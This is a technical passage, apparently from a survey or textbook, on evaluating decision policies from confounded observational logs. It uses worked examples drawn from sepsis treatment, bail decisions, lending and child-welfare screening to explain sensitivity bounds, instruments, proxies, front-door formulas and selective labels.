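Bruns-Smith and Zhou (2023), in *Robust Fitted-Q-Evaluation and Iteration under Sequentially Exogenous Unobserved Confounders*, compute such a range when fresh confounders may affect every decision. Because the confounders are fresh each time, the recorded states still form a Markov process under the target policy. Earlier states should also not help to predict the next state once the current state and action are known, which an analyst can test in the log. This test does not measure how strongly the confounders influence the action.

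Robust fitted Q-iteration works backwards from the last decision. At each step, every record has a target, $Y_t$, equal to the immediate reward plus the value already estimated for the next state. Ordinary fitted Q-iteration regresses these targets on state and action and uses the prediction, an estimate of the average target, as the action's value. The robust version instead uses the lowest value of that average that the marginal sensitivity model allows.

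The first task is to find a quantile. For each state and action, the analyst estimates the level $Z_t$ below which a share $q=1/(1+\Gamma)$ of the targets falls. The worst-case value is then

$$\alpha_t\,\mathbb{E}[Y_t\mid s,a]+(1-\alpha_t)\,\mathbb{E}[Y_t\mid s,a,\;Y_t\le Z_t],\qquad \alpha_t=\mu+\frac{1-\mu}{\Gamma},$$

where $\mu$ is the nominal propensity. The first term is the ordinary average and the second is the average of the worst targets.

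Suppose an action leads to three equally likely next states worth 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, with no immediate reward. The ordinary value is 0.6. With $\Gamma=2$ and a propensity of 0.5, $q$ is one third and $\alpha_t$ is 0.75, so the worst-case value is 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.525. The calculation for the previous decision uses 0.525 as the next value and applies another reduction, so the reductions accumulate along the record.

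The quantile is itself an estimate, and an error in it would pass straight into the value. To prevent this, the analyst adds a correction to each target before the regression:

$$\tilde Y_t=\alpha_t Y_t+\frac{1-\alpha_t}{q}\Big(Y_t\mathbf 1[Y_t\le Z_t]-Z_t\big(\mathbf 1[Y_t\le Z_t]-q\big)\Big).$$

The term containing $Z_t$ outside the indicator averages to zero when the quantile is right. When the quantile is slightly wrong, this term cancels most of the resulting error, and what remains depends on the square of the mistake in the quantile. Regressing $\tilde Y_t$ on state and action then gives the robust action values. The analyst picks the best action in each state and moves back one time step.

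In a simulation with four decisions, 25 variables and $\Gamma=15$, the correction reduced the mean squared error of the estimated worst-case value from 433 to 2.7. In a harder setting with 100 variables and 600 records, it reduced how often the algorithm chose the wrong action from 48 percent to 30 percent, close to the ordinary algorithm's 28 percent at $\Gamma=1$. These results measure how accurately each algorithm computes the worst case and do not show that planning for it leads to better decisions.

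How fast the range widens depends on the process. Bruns-Smith and Zhou study a simple model in which each state is a multiple of the last plus noise. They show that the gap between the ordinary and worst-case values grows at most linearly with the number of decisions if disturbances fade, quadratically if they persist at full strength, and exponentially if they build up. The bounds are exact for two actions and still valid for more, but they may then be too wide because the worst cases for different actions may require propensities that do not add up to 1.

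Bruns-Smith and Zhou also applied the algorithm to the MIMIC-III sepsis records, with the usual 25 dose combinations and up to 11 decisions per patient. The reward was 1 for discharge and −1 for death. The ordinary learned policy looked strongly beneficial for most patients. At $\Gamma=2$, however, its average worst-case value was slightly negative, and about 1,600 starting states had values at or below −1, the value of certain death. Anything below −1 is estimation error, because no true value can be that low. The robust policy's average worst-case value stayed above zero, and about 1,000 starting states had values at or below −1. At $\Gamma=3$, even the robust policy's values were mostly negative.

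As $\Gamma$ rose from 1 to 2.5, the robust policy left many more patients untreated and gave fluids alone to fewer. The number receiving both fluids and vasopressors increased more than tenfold. Part of the shift towards no treatment may come from the worst-case rule, which favours actions that doctors took often. The rule does not explain the increase in combined treatment. Bruns-Smith and Zhou do not offer the results as medical advice.

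The ranges also do not account for confounders that persist, such as heart failure or a decision to move to comfort care. They may be more useful where some experimentation is possible. In a preliminary simulation, Bruns-Smith and Zhou used the robust upper limits to rule out overoptimistic values in an algorithm that was still trying out actions. It learned faster than an algorithm with no old data, which in turn did better than one that used the confounded records without correcting for confounding.

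### Reasons that persist

A persistent hidden trait can make the usual methods give wrong answers even if the decision maker ignored it. Suppose 200 patients have an illness with two stages, and half of them carry a gene. At each stage, carriers recover only with a drug, and the others recover only without it. Patients who don't recover from the first stage do not reach the second. Doctors don't know about the gene and toss a coin at each stage to decide whether to give the drug.

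Of the patients who pass the first stage, 50 are carriers who got the drug and 50 are non-carriers who did not. If the recorded state omits the earlier treatment, all 100 look the same. At the second stage, the drug works for half of those who receive it. A fitted method multiplies the two success rates and values "always give the drug" at 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. But every carrier would pass both stages, so the true value is 0.50.

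This example has no confounding, and weighting whole records by their propensities would give the right answer on average. The error comes from the Markov assumption. Kausik and colleagues prove that over many steps the fitted method can miss almost all of a policy's value in this way, even at $\Gamma=1$ and with infinite data. The robust version is unreliable too, because its lower bound at $\Gamma=1$ is the ordinary estimate.

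If a hidden trait persists, takes only a few values and changes how patients respond, an analyst may also be able to infer each patient's type from a long enough record. Kausik and colleagues sort the records into clusters with similar transitions, evaluate the target policy within each cluster, and average the results, weighted by cluster size. The trait is constant within a cluster, so it no longer confounds the estimates made there.

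This method gives a single value, but its conditions are demanding. The analyst must supply the number of types, and the types must respond differently in at least one state and action that each of them visits often enough. The rules governing transitions must not change over time, and each record must be long enough for the process to settle into its usual pattern. Kausik and colleagues tested the method on the sepsis simulator with diabetes hidden, where it clearly outperformed methods that ignored the confounder. The simulated records ran to 60 steps, or ten days at four hours a step, whereas the average stay in the real sepsis data was about 13 steps.

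For shorter records, Rose, Moodie and Shortreed (2022), in *Monte Carlo Sensitivity Analysis for Unmeasured Confounding in Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, suggest using outside knowledge about the trait in the estimate. They consider methods that start by estimating the best final treatment, then adjust each patient's outcome to what it would have been under that treatment, and use the adjusted outcome to evaluate the previous treatment. A persistent confounder biases the estimate for the final treatment and therefore the adjusted outcome. The adjusted outcome and the confounder itself then both bias the estimate for the earlier treatment.

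The analyst specifies plausible distributions for the trait's effect on the outcome and for its relationship to treatment and recorded history. A computer repeatedly draws values from these distributions, calculates the bias they imply at the last stage, removes it and works backwards with the corrected outcomes. It also resamples the patients each time, so the spread of results reflects both sampling error and uncertainty about the trait. The results show what is likely if the distributions are right, so they are less cautious than a worst-case bound. The method also requires the trait to be unrelated to later measurements, given the recorded history and treatment. Heart failure would violate this requirement if it affected the next blood pressure reading.

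### Estimating the person and the time

Yu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Two-way Deconfounder for Off-policy Evaluation in Causal Reinforcement Learning*, allow some change over time. They assume that every hidden influence is either a fixed trait of one person, such as education, or something that affects everyone at a given moment, such as a holiday. With $N$ people and $T$ steps, the analyst must then estimate $N+T$ hidden quantities instead of $N\times T$. For the 3,707 sepsis patients they studied, with up to 20 steps each, that is about 3,700 instead of 74,000.

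A neural network assigns a short list of numbers to each person and each step. It adjusts these numbers to predict the action taken, the reward and the next state, since a confounder should affect all three. To evaluate a target policy, the analyst simulates each person's record again with the estimated numbers, letting the target policy choose the actions.

The assumption suits an online shop, whose customers all experience a holiday on the same day. It fits a hospital less well, because patients arrive on different dates. If steps are counted from admission or the onset of illness, two patients at their fifth step don't share the same weather or staffing. The model also excludes a doctor's impression that one patient has worsened since the morning, because that impression is specific to both that patient and that moment.

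Yu and colleagues prove that the estimate's error is small if the network recovers the hidden quantities accurately. They show that this recovery is possible in a linear model but assume it for the neural network. They compared nine methods in two simulations that satisfied the two-way assumption, the second of which modelled tumour growth, and theirs usually had the lowest error. Leaving out either the personal or the time effects made their method much worse. Learning from the doctors' actions as well as the outcomes helped in the first simulation but hurt in the tumour simulation.

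They then added hidden influences specific to a particular person at a particular time. In the first simulation, the method kept its advantage until these entirely replaced the two-way influences, but in the tumour example it lost it at the mildest violation they tried.

The sepsis records provide little evidence either way. Yu and colleagues compared predictions of the next reward and state on a held-out tenth of the data. Their method had an average error of 0.251, against 0.252 for a similar model with no hidden confounders, and the standard errors were about 0.005. The difference is far too small to show that the method can infer unobserved confounders, though they present it as evidence of this. Both models also ranked a policy tailored to the patient above random, high-dose and low-dose policies. Yu and colleagues treat this as the correct ranking, although no trial has confirmed it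 for these patients.

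## Which additional variables can recover the true value?

Some logs contain a variable that can narrow the range of possible policy values to a single number. The variable may be a source of chance variation in the decisions, an imperfect measurement of the confounder, or a step between the action and its outcome. Each kind works only under assumptions about how the variable arose, and only some of those assumptions can be confirmed from the log.

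### A reminder shown at random

Suppose half of a hospital's patients are frail, and the files do not record frailty. Without a certain drug, 70 percent of robust patients and 20 percent of frail ones recover. The drug raises both rates by 20 percentage points. Doctors give it mostly to frail patients, and the hospital's software reminds them about the drug for a random half of all patients.

| | No reminder | Reminder |
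|---|---|---|
| Robust patients who get the drug | 20% | 40% |
| Frail patients who get the drug | 60% | 80% |
| All patients who get the drug | 40% | 60% |
| All patients who recover | 53% | 57% |

In the log as a whole, 55 percent of treated patients recover, and so do 55 percent of untreated ones. The drug looks useless.

The reminder allows a fairer comparison. It appeared at random, so both halves contain the same share of frail patients. Per 100 patients, it led to 20 more treatments and 4 more recoveries. If it can affect recovery only through the drug, those 20 treatments produced those 4 recoveries:

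$$\text{effect}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[r\mid z=1]-\mathbb{E}[r\mid z=0]}{\mathbb{E}[a\mid z=1]-\mathbb{E}[a\mid z=0]}=\frac{0.57-0.53}{0.60-0.40}=0.20 .$$

The reminder, $z$, is an instrument. In the causal diagram, its only arrow leads to the action, giving the path $z\to a\to r$. An instrument must change the action, share no hidden cause with the outcome, and affect the outcome only through the action. The last condition often fails. If the reminder also prompted doctors to order a blood test that saved one patient in 100, the ratio would be 5/20, and the analyst would wrongly estimate the drug's effect at 25 points.

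Even a valid instrument gives the effect only for people whose treatment it changed. To apply the ratio to everyone, the analyst can assume that the effect does not depend on the confounder, or that the instrument changes treatment equally often at every value of the confounder. The first assumption is doubtful when people choose each action for those who will benefit from it. In the album example, recommending jazz instead of pop gains 0.3 for a jazz fan and loses 0.7 for anyone else. If a random prompt changed only the recommendations made to fans, the ratio would be 0.3, and applying it to everyone would make jazz look better for all listeners.

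Researchers have used instruments that don't come from software, such as the random offer of job training, which some applicants ignored, and the assignment of court cases to lenient or strict judges.

### Instruments over many decisions

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *An Instrumental Variable Approach to Confounded Off-Policy Evaluation*, extended the ratio to long sequences with two possible actions and a two-valued instrument at each step. Their method rests on a set of weights. Let $p_1(s)$ and $p_0(s)$ be the shares of people in state $s$ who receive the action with and without the instrument, and let $\pi(s)$ be the share who would receive it under the target policy. The weights are

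$$c(1\mid s)=\frac{\pi(s)-p_0(s)}{p_1(s)-p_0(s)},\qquad c(0\mid s)=\frac{p_1(s)-\pi(s)}{p_1(s)-p_0(s)} .$$

For "treat everyone" in the reminder example, the weights are 3 and −2, so the value is 3 × 0.57 − 2 × 0.53 = 0.65. This is correct, since 90 percent of robust and 40 percent of frail patients recover with the drug. One weight is negative because the method extrapolates in a straight line from treatment rates of 40 and 60 percent to 100 percent.

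For a sequence, the analyst estimates an action-value function that also depends on the instrument:

$$V^\pi(s)=\sum_z c(z\mid s)\sum_a p(a\mid z,s)\,Q^\pi(s,z,a).$$

$Q^\pi$ should include the instrument as an extra input because the instrument carries information about the confounder. In the example, 75 percent of patients treated without a reminder are frail, compared with 67 percent of those treated after one. The analyst estimates $Q^\pi$ by repeated regression, as in fitted Q-iteration.

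A doubly robust correction then protects against some modelling errors. The model of how people respond to the instrument must be correct, and so must either $Q^\pi$ or both the probabilities of the instrument and the ratio of how often each state occurs under the target policy to how often it occurs in the log. Using ratios for single states avoids long products of weights.

The basic method requires confounders to be drawn anew at each step, and their effect on the reward and the next state must not interact with the action's effect. Xu and colleagues state this no-interaction condition only for the average next state. The value of later decisions usually depends on the whole distribution of the next state, so the condition generally has to be stronger.

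They compared their estimator with three that ignore confounding, using simulated records of 100 steps each. Their estimator had the smallest error at every sample size, and the errors of the other three hardly fell as the number of records grew. The simulation satisfied the no-interaction condition exactly. The other three methods also received the instrument as an ordinary state variable, which can make confounding worse. In the reminder example, comparing patients within each half changes the drug's apparent effect from zero to slightly harmful.

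The application comes from a short-video platform that advertises an app. The company decided at random whether to bid for each advertising slot, and bidding made the user much more likely to see its advertisement. The unrecorded confounders include rival companies' bids and the advertisement the user sees if the company loses. Random bidding is a convincing instrument, but the no-interaction condition is less convincing, because showing the company's advertisement presumably matters more when the alternative is an advertisement for a competing app than when it is one for shampoo.

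For privacy reasons, Xu and colleagues report results from an artificial environment fitted to the platform's data. Their estimator had almost no bias there, while the other estimators clearly underestimated the policy's value. But they calculated the "true" value with the same instrument formula that their estimator uses, so the result shows that the estimator computes the formula accurately, but not whether the formula is right for the platform's users.

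### Two imperfect measurements

A proxy carries imperfect information about the confounder. Suppose the same hospital shows no reminders, but a nurse records whether each patient looks frail on arrival. The note is right for 80 percent of frail and robust patients alike, and the doctors do not see it. They give the drug to 70 percent of frail patients and 30 percent of robust ones.

Treating the note as if it were frailty removes only part of the confounding bias, raising the estimate for "treat everyone" from 0.55 to 0.58 when the true value is 0.65. An analyst who knew the note's error rates could remove the remaining bias, but nobody has recorded them. A second proxy for frailty can make up for the missing error rates.

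Suppose the file also shows whether each patient was in hospital the year before, and half of the treated patients were. Frailty makes an earlier stay more likely, and the stay is linked to recovery only through frailty. The analyst can then compare treated patients who had an earlier stay with those who did not.

| Treated patients | Frail (not recorded) | Noted as frail | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
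| Earlier hospital stay | 80% | 68% | 50% |
| No earlier stay | 60% | 56% | 60% |

Let $w$ be the note and $z$ the earlier stay. A bridge function, $b(w,a)$, assigns a number to each value of the note so that its average among patients of each hidden type equals their average outcome:

$$\mathbb{E}[b(w,a)\mid u,a]=\mathbb{E}[r\mid u,a].$$

The analyst cannot solve this equation without seeing $u$. But among treated patients the earlier stay is related to the note and to recovery only through frailty, so the same function must satisfy an equation in recorded variables:

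$$\mathbb{E}[b(w,a)\mid z,a]=\mathbb{E}[r\mid z,a].$$

With a binary confounder and binary proxies, this is a pair of linear equations:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.68&0.32\\0.56&0.44\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}b(\text{frail})\\b(\text{robust})\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.50\\0.60\end{pmatrix}.$$

Inverting the matrix gives about 0.23 for a "frail" note and 1.07 for a "robust" one. The second number exceeds 1 because the inversion corrects for the frail patients whom the nurse recorded as robust. Half of all patients, treated or not, have a "frail" note and half have a "robust" one, so the value of treating everyone is 0.5 × 0.23 + 0.5 × 1.07 = 0.65.

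The inversion works only if the two rows differ, and the proxies need at least as many distinct values as the confounder. The two proxies must also be unrelated once frailty is fixed. If the nurse copied some of the notes from last year's discharge letter, they would share errors with the record of the earlier stay, and the equations would give the wrong answer without any warning. (The human's choice can itself serve as a proxy for what that person knew.)

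### Undiagnosed diabetes in a simulator

In *Proximal Reinforcement Learning*, Bennett and Kallus (2021) apply bridge functions to sequences of decisions. The patient's true condition is a hidden state, and the file holds a noisy observation of it. The previous observation can take the place of the earlier hospital stay, and the current one can take the place of the nurse's note.

This choice works only for target policies that use the current observation alone. For policies that also use recent history, the analyst can take an older observation, though it may be only weakly related to the present. The analyst can also split the current record into two parts with unrelated errors. In a school, these might be a special test given only while researchers were collecting data and the ordinary marks that the new policy would use.

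The estimator also solves a second bridge equation, whose solution replaces the inverse propensity weight, and combines both solutions in the doubly robust form. It finds the weights from the first decision to the last, then the outcome bridges from the last to the first, so errors can build up from one decision to the next.

Bennett and Kallus tested it on a sepsis simulator like the one Namkoong and colleagues used, with three decisions per patient. For a random 25 percent of patients, the file always lists "not diabetic", whether or not that is true. The simulated doctors know who is diabetic. They choose the best treatment 90 percent of the time and otherwise pick one at random. A standard algorithm learned the target policy from these files. The policy's true value is −2.28, worse than the doctors' −1.80. The table shows results over 50 simulated datasets of 10,000 patients each.

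| Method | Average estimate | Correctly ranked the new policy below the doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model that trusts the file | −1.26 | 0% |
| Bridge functions, best single tuning | −2.37 | 82% |
| Bridge functions, median over tunings | −2.46 | 100% |

The standard model would have led the hospital to adopt a worse policy every time. The other naive estimate, the average logged reward, measures only the results of the doctors' own decisions.

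The percentages cover only one pair of policies, so they show how stable the verdict was across datasets but give little indication of how often the method would rank other policies correctly. Estimates from the best single tuning had a standard deviation of 0.60. The median rule runs all 81 tunings, discards impossible values and takes the median of the rest, which cut the standard deviation to 0.18. Its estimates were also 0.18 too low on average, which makes the correct verdict more likely when the new policy really is worse.

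The simulator has 2,880 hidden states but only 1,440 possible observations, so it does not satisfy the simple counting condition. The diabetes flag also cannot distinguish an undiagnosed diabetic from a patient without diabetes at any step. The good result may therefore be partly due to this particular set-up.

### When one recorded step carries the whole effect

Suppose doctors can mark an antibiotic order urgent, and the mark affects the patient only by changing whether the first dose arrives within an hour. The dose arrives within an hour for 80 percent of urgent orders and 30 percent of routine ones. Apart from the mark, delays depend only on how busy the pharmacy is. Doctors mark more orders urgent for patients who look ill, but nobody records how ill a patient looks.

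The timing of the dose, $m$, is a mediator, a step on the path $a\to m\to r$. The confounder still affects both the action and the outcome, but it has no arrow to the mediator. Judea Pearl's front-door formula uses this structure:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y(a)]=\sum_m P(m\mid a)\sum_{a'}P(a')\,\mathbb{E}[r\mid m,a'].$$

The inner sum estimates the effect of timing by comparing early and late doses among orders with the same mark, then averaging over the marks. This removes the confounding between timing and recovery. The outer sum accounts for how the mark changes the timing.

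Suppose doctors mark half of all orders urgent, and recovery rates are as follows.

| | Dose within an hour | Later dose |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent order | 58% | 48% |
| Routine order | 82% | 72% |

In the raw log, 56 percent of patients with urgent orders recover, compared with 75 percent of those with routine orders, so urgency looks harmful. Averaged over the two kinds of order, the recovery rate is 70 percent with an early dose and 60 percent with a late one. The overall recovery rate would therefore be 68 percent (0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.60) if every order were marked urgent and 63 percent if none were.

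The formula fails if the mark has any other effect, such as bringing a senior doctor to the bedside. It also fails if the nurses hurry for patients who look ill. Suppose half of all patients look ill, and 80 percent of their orders are urgent, compared with 20 percent for other patients. After an urgent order, 85 percent of ill-looking patients and 60 percent of the others get an early dose. After a routine order, 50 percent and 25 percent do. The overall shares of early doses stay at 80 percent after urgent orders and 30 percent after routine ones. If an early dose still adds 10 points for every patient, urgency adds 3.5 points, but the formula gives only 0.6.

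### Borrowing from a trial or another site

A small randomised sample can correct a large log if the confounding follows a simpler pattern than the outcomes do. Suppose a music service wants to know how well the jazz album would do in each of ten age groups. It has millions of confounded records but can recommend the album to only 100 randomly chosen listeners, ten from each group. If the true success rate is near 40 percent, the random sample alone estimates each group's rate with a standard error of about 0.15. But if the log is wrong by the same amount in every group, the service can use all 100 listeners to estimate that one error. Subtracting it from the log's precise figures reduces each group's standard error to about 0.05.

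The gain comes entirely from assuming that the error is the same for all listeners. If the people choosing the albums knew younger listeners' tastes better than older listeners', the correction would be too small for the young and too large for the old. The randomised sample is large enough to detect a big difference in error between the age groups, but not a modest one.

Data from other places can also mislead, because patients or care may differ there. Suppose a hospital wants to estimate how its patients, half of whom have poor kidney function, would do on a drug. At hospital A, 80 percent of patients with normal kidney function recover on the drug, as do 40 percent of those with poor kidney function. These rates would be the same at the first hospital, but only 20 percent of hospital A's patients have poor kidney function. Hospital B has the right mix of patients but different aftercare.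 Combining A's recovery rates with B's patient mix gives an estimate of 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.60. Hospital A's average of 0.72 would be too high because fewer of its patients have poor kidney function, and B's average would reflect the wrong aftercare.

Liao, Ren and Yang generalise this calculation in *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*. With $w$ for kidney function, the target is

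$$\mathbb{E}^*[Y(a)\mid x]=\sum_w \mathbb{E}^{A}[Y(w,a)\mid x]\;P^{B}(w\mid x),$$

where $Y(w,a)$ is the outcome if both $w$ and the action were set from outside. Hidden factors may have influenced the doctors at hospital A, so its recorded averages do not give the first term. The method recovers it with instruments for both $w$ and the action, by solving an equation similar to the one for the bridge function.

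If the action changes $w$, then $w$ is a mediator and its distribution at hospital B may be confounded too. Liao and colleagues handle this confounding with proxies and a second bridge function. Unlike the front-door formula, their method allows the action to affect the outcome directly and hidden factors to influence both the action and the mediator. It requires more assumptions, including some about which parts of the process each site shares with the target.

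They also extend the approach to sequences of decisions. Their example is a policy for controlling a strain of influenza in one region, learned from records of the same strain elsewhere and of related strains in that region.

### What an analyst can check

| Additional data | What the data can show | What the analyst has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Instrument | Whether it changes the action | No other route to the outcome; how its influence and the action's effect vary with the confounder |
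| Two proxies | Whether they are related among people who received the same action | No link between them except through the confounder |
| Mediator | Whether it varies within each action | No other effect of the action; no hidden cause of the mediator |
| Small trial | Whether the log's error differs greatly between groups | The pattern of the error within those groups |
| Other sites | Whether they include people like those at the target | Which parts of the process are the same |

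Knowing how the data were generated can support some of these assumptions. For example, randomising an instrument removes any hidden cause it might share with the outcome, and online platforms that randomise part of their traffic can often do this. But a randomised instrument can still affect the outcome other than through the action.

An analyst can also measure how strong an instrument is. A weak instrument makes the estimate less precise and increases the bias from small violations of the instrument's assumptions. In the reminder example, with 10,000 patients in each half, the estimated drug effect of 0.20 has a standard error of about 0.036. If the reminder changed the treatment of only 2 patients in 100 instead of 20, the standard error would be about 0.36. The blood test that saved one patient in 100 raised the estimated effect from 0.20 to 0.25. With the weaker reminder, it would raise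 the estimate to 0.70, and more records would reduce the standard error without reducing this bias.

Weak proxies similarly make the estimate more sensitive to error. In the nurse's-note example, an error of one percentage point in the difference in recovery rates between the two groups of treated patients shifts the final estimate by half a point. If 71 percent of patients with an earlier stay were frail, compared with 69 percent of those without one, the same error would shift the estimate by 9.5 points.

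Liao and colleagues prove an error bound for sequences of decisions that includes a constant between 0 and 1, which measures how informative the instruments are. The part of the bound that comes from estimating rewards and transitions is inversely proportional to this constant, so an instrument half as informative requires about four times as many records for the same accuracy.

Nearly all the evidence that these methods work comes from simulations. Liao and colleagues tested theirs on a small artificial model built to satisfy the assumptions, and Bennett and Kallus describe their experiments as a proof of concept. Only Xu and colleagues started from real decisions, but they also evaluated their estimator in an artificial environment. None of the three compared an estimate with a trial result, which researchers did for the hormone pill and the Facebook advertisements.

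## What can be learned from the human choices themselves?

When a judge refuses bail, no one can learn whether the defendant would have returned to court. When a lender turns down an application, the lender never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid. In the earlier drug examples, every patient had some recorded outcome, but here one of the two choices leaves no outcome to record. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, points out that it affects any AI system meant to improve such decisions, because the data used to evaluate the system come from those same decisions.

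Outcomes are not missing at random, because judges release the defendants they expect to return to court, partly for reasons that are not recorded, such as a relative who came to the hearing. A model trained on released defendants may therefore underestimate the risk of those whom judges detained. But the choices are also evidence, because judges with similar cases decide differently and each decision reflects something the judge noticed.

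### Lenient and strict judges

Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues proposed a method called contraction in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). Contraction requires judges who differ in leniency and a court that assigns cases to them more or less at random.

In a hypothetical example, two judges each receive 1,000 randomly assigned defendants. Judge A releases 900, of whom 180 fail to appear in court. Judge B releases 800, of whom 144 fail to appear. To find out whether an algorithm could do better than Judge B at the same release rate, an analyst starts with the 900 people Judge A released, because all their outcomes are recorded. The algorithm ranks them by predicted risk, and the analyst counts the riskiest 100 as detained. If 50 of those 100 had failed to appear, 130 failures remain among the other 800. Judge B had 144 failures among the same number released from a comparable caseload,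 so the algorithm chose the additional detentions better.

This comparison never uses the outcome of a detained defendant, because the algorithm detains only people whom Judge A released. It remains valid even if both judges relied on unrecorded information. It fails if cases aren't randomly assigned to judges, for example if Judge A sits in a court that handles milder charges. It also can't evaluate a release rate above Judge A's, because it can only shrink the group that Judge A released.

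Contraction evaluates a combination in which a lenient judge decides first and the algorithm then detains more people. An algorithm working alone might release some of the 100 people whom Judge A detained. Suppose it released 30 of them and detained 30 more of the people Judge A had released. If 12 of those 30 additional detainees had failed to appear, the known failures would fall to 118. The 30 newly released people could add between 0 and 30 failures, so the total would lie between 118 and 148. Judge B's total of 144 falls within that range, so the advantage over Judge B would no longer be certain.

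In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) estimated that an algorithm making bail decisions in New York City could reduce crime, measured as failure to appear in court, by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9 percent fewer people without increasing crime. These estimates come from a simulation that re-ranks all defendants, including those the judges had jailed. It fills in the missing outcomes from released defendants with similar records, which assumes no unobserved confounding. The comparison between lenient and strict judges does not need this assumption and also favoured the algorithm, but it provides no direct evidence about the people whom even the lenient judges jailed.

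A later study by the economist Ashesh Rambachan used 758,027 pretrial decisions from the same city. Courthouse News, in *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*, quotes his estimate that at least 20 percent of judges make systematic mistakes when predicting misconduct from defendants' characteristics. He cautioned that replacing judges would not necessarily be an improvement, because that depends on what the justice system is trying to achieve.

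### Limits on the missing outcomes

Even without an algorithm to test, the two judges' records limit what the failure rate could be if everyone were released. Judge A's caseload would produce between 180 and 280 failures per 1,000, depending on how many of the 100 people he detained would have failed. Judge B's would produce between 144 and 344. Cases are assigned at random, so both ranges apply to the same population, and its failure rate must lie between 18 and 28 percent (ignoring chance differences between the caseloads).

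Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, build a general method on limits of this kind. For a loan, let $m(x)$ be the default rate among approved applicants with file $x$, and let $\delta(x)$ be the amount by which the rate among the others would have been higher. Then

$$P(\text{default}\mid x)=m(x)+P(\text{no loan}\mid x)\,\delta(x).$$

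If 80 percent of applicants with a given file received a loan and 10 percent of those defaulted, the default rate if all of them had received loans could be anywhere from 8 to 28 percent. If an analyst assumes that the rejected applicants would have defaulted between 0 and 20 percentage points more often, the range narrows to 10 to 14 percent. The assumed limits on this difference, $\delta(x)$, can come from an instrument, such as random assignment to judges, or from a proxy, such as defaults on other loans.

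This approach bounds the hidden difference in outcomes, whereas the sensitivity parameter $\Gamma$ bounds the hidden influence on choices. Rambachan and his co-authors argue that the choices can be hard to reason about. A loan exists only if the bank offers it and the applicant accepts the terms, and an analyst may understand the first decision but know little about the second. A loan officer may find it easier to estimate how much riskier the applicants who didn't end up with loans would have been.

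Rambachan and colleagues applied the method to personal loan applications at a large Australian bank. Changing the assumptions about the missing borrowers substantially changed which applicants the credit scores classed as high-risk. An analysis that ignored confounding suggested that an existing score was more accurate for people with higher incomes. They also report how much confounding would make this disparity disappear, so that people who know the bank can judge whether that much is plausible.

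Missing outcomes also complicate legal questions about discrimination. A regulator may ask whether a lender could have used another algorithm that was just as accurate but treated two groups more equally. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, study the frontier of algorithms that can't be made fairer, or more accurate for either group, without getting worse in another of these respects. Under unconfoundedness, meaning that the missing outcomes depend only on recorded variables, the data determine a single frontier.

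Without assuming anything about how people selected the cases, Liu and her co-authors can still sometimes rule out the algorithm in use. They measure accuracy by the share of wrong decisions and fairness by the gap between the two groups' approval rates. The gap does not depend on the missing outcomes, which makes the problem easier. If the bank approved 80 percent of a type of applicant that is equally common in both groups, and 90 percent of those approved repaid, then at least 72 percent of the type would repay, whatever the refused applicants would have done. When these figures hold in each group, an algorithm that refuses the whole type is wrong more often than one that approves it, and switching from refusal to approval would not change the gap. In such cases, Liu and her co-authors construct one alternative that is more accurate for both groups under every possible set of missing outcomes.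 They are still developing software and empirical applications.

### When experts agree

Contraction relies on disagreement among judges. If every judge detains people charged with murder, the logs contain no outcomes for murder defendants who were released. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) suggests using the judges' agreement as a substitute for the missing outcome.

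The analyst fits a model to estimate how often experts with a given file would choose the action that reveals the outcome. If the estimate is below, say, 5 percent, the analyst records the experts' implied prediction as though it were the outcome. The algorithm learns from these labels and from the real outcomes in other cases. This fills a gap in overlap but does not address confounding, because cases with the same file never receive a substitute label if hidden information leads experts to decide them differently.

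The researchers tested this on records from a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, where call workers decide which reports to investigate. They used the first referral for each of 47,305 children. The outcome was whether the child was living away from home under a placement order at any point in the next 730 days. In the real data, the substitute labels hardly changed accuracy, because there were few types of call that workers almost always dismissed. The labels helped a great deal in a partly synthetic version of the data, but there the researchers had set the outcome of every dismissed call to "no placement", so the workers' dismissals were correct by construction.

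Usually only one worker handles each call, so agreement among workers is hard to observe. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) infer it in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* by training a model to predict the workers' decisions, then estimating how much each worker's past decisions influenced each prediction. If many workers influenced a confident prediction, they probably agree about such cases, but if the influence came mostly from one worker, the prediction may reflect only that person's habits. Adding the inferred agreement to the training labels improved precision for children whom workers considered at high risk but whose risk the placement outcome did not capture.

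Agreement can also come from a shared mistake. If every lender refuses applicants from one district because they all believe its residents don't repay, the method labels all those applicants as defaulting. The resulting model will refuse them with high confidence, although none of them ever received a loan. De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that one cannot tell from the data alone whether experts agree because they are right. They suggest comparing decision rates between demographic groups as a warning sign, but a difference in rates would not establish whether the experts are right.

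Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, reaches a related conclusion about screening job applications. Inconsistent decisions act a little like an experiment, because a screener sometimes passes applicants they would reject on another day. In his model, an algorithm can correct a human bias only if the past decisions were inconsistent enough. If they were consistent, the algorithm will reproduce the bias or make it worse.

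### The expert's pick as a clue

In the two-audience example, the person choosing an album knows each listener's taste, but the log does not record it. Her pick therefore carries information that a recommender could use if it saw the pick before choosing. With an error rate of 10 percent, the 1,000 listeners divide as follows.

| Expert's pick | Listeners | Jazz fans among them | Average reward of jazz | Average reward of pop |
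|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jazz | 420 | 360 | 0.86 | 0.70 (not in the log) |
| Pop | 580 | 40 | 0.07 (not in the log) | 0.70 |

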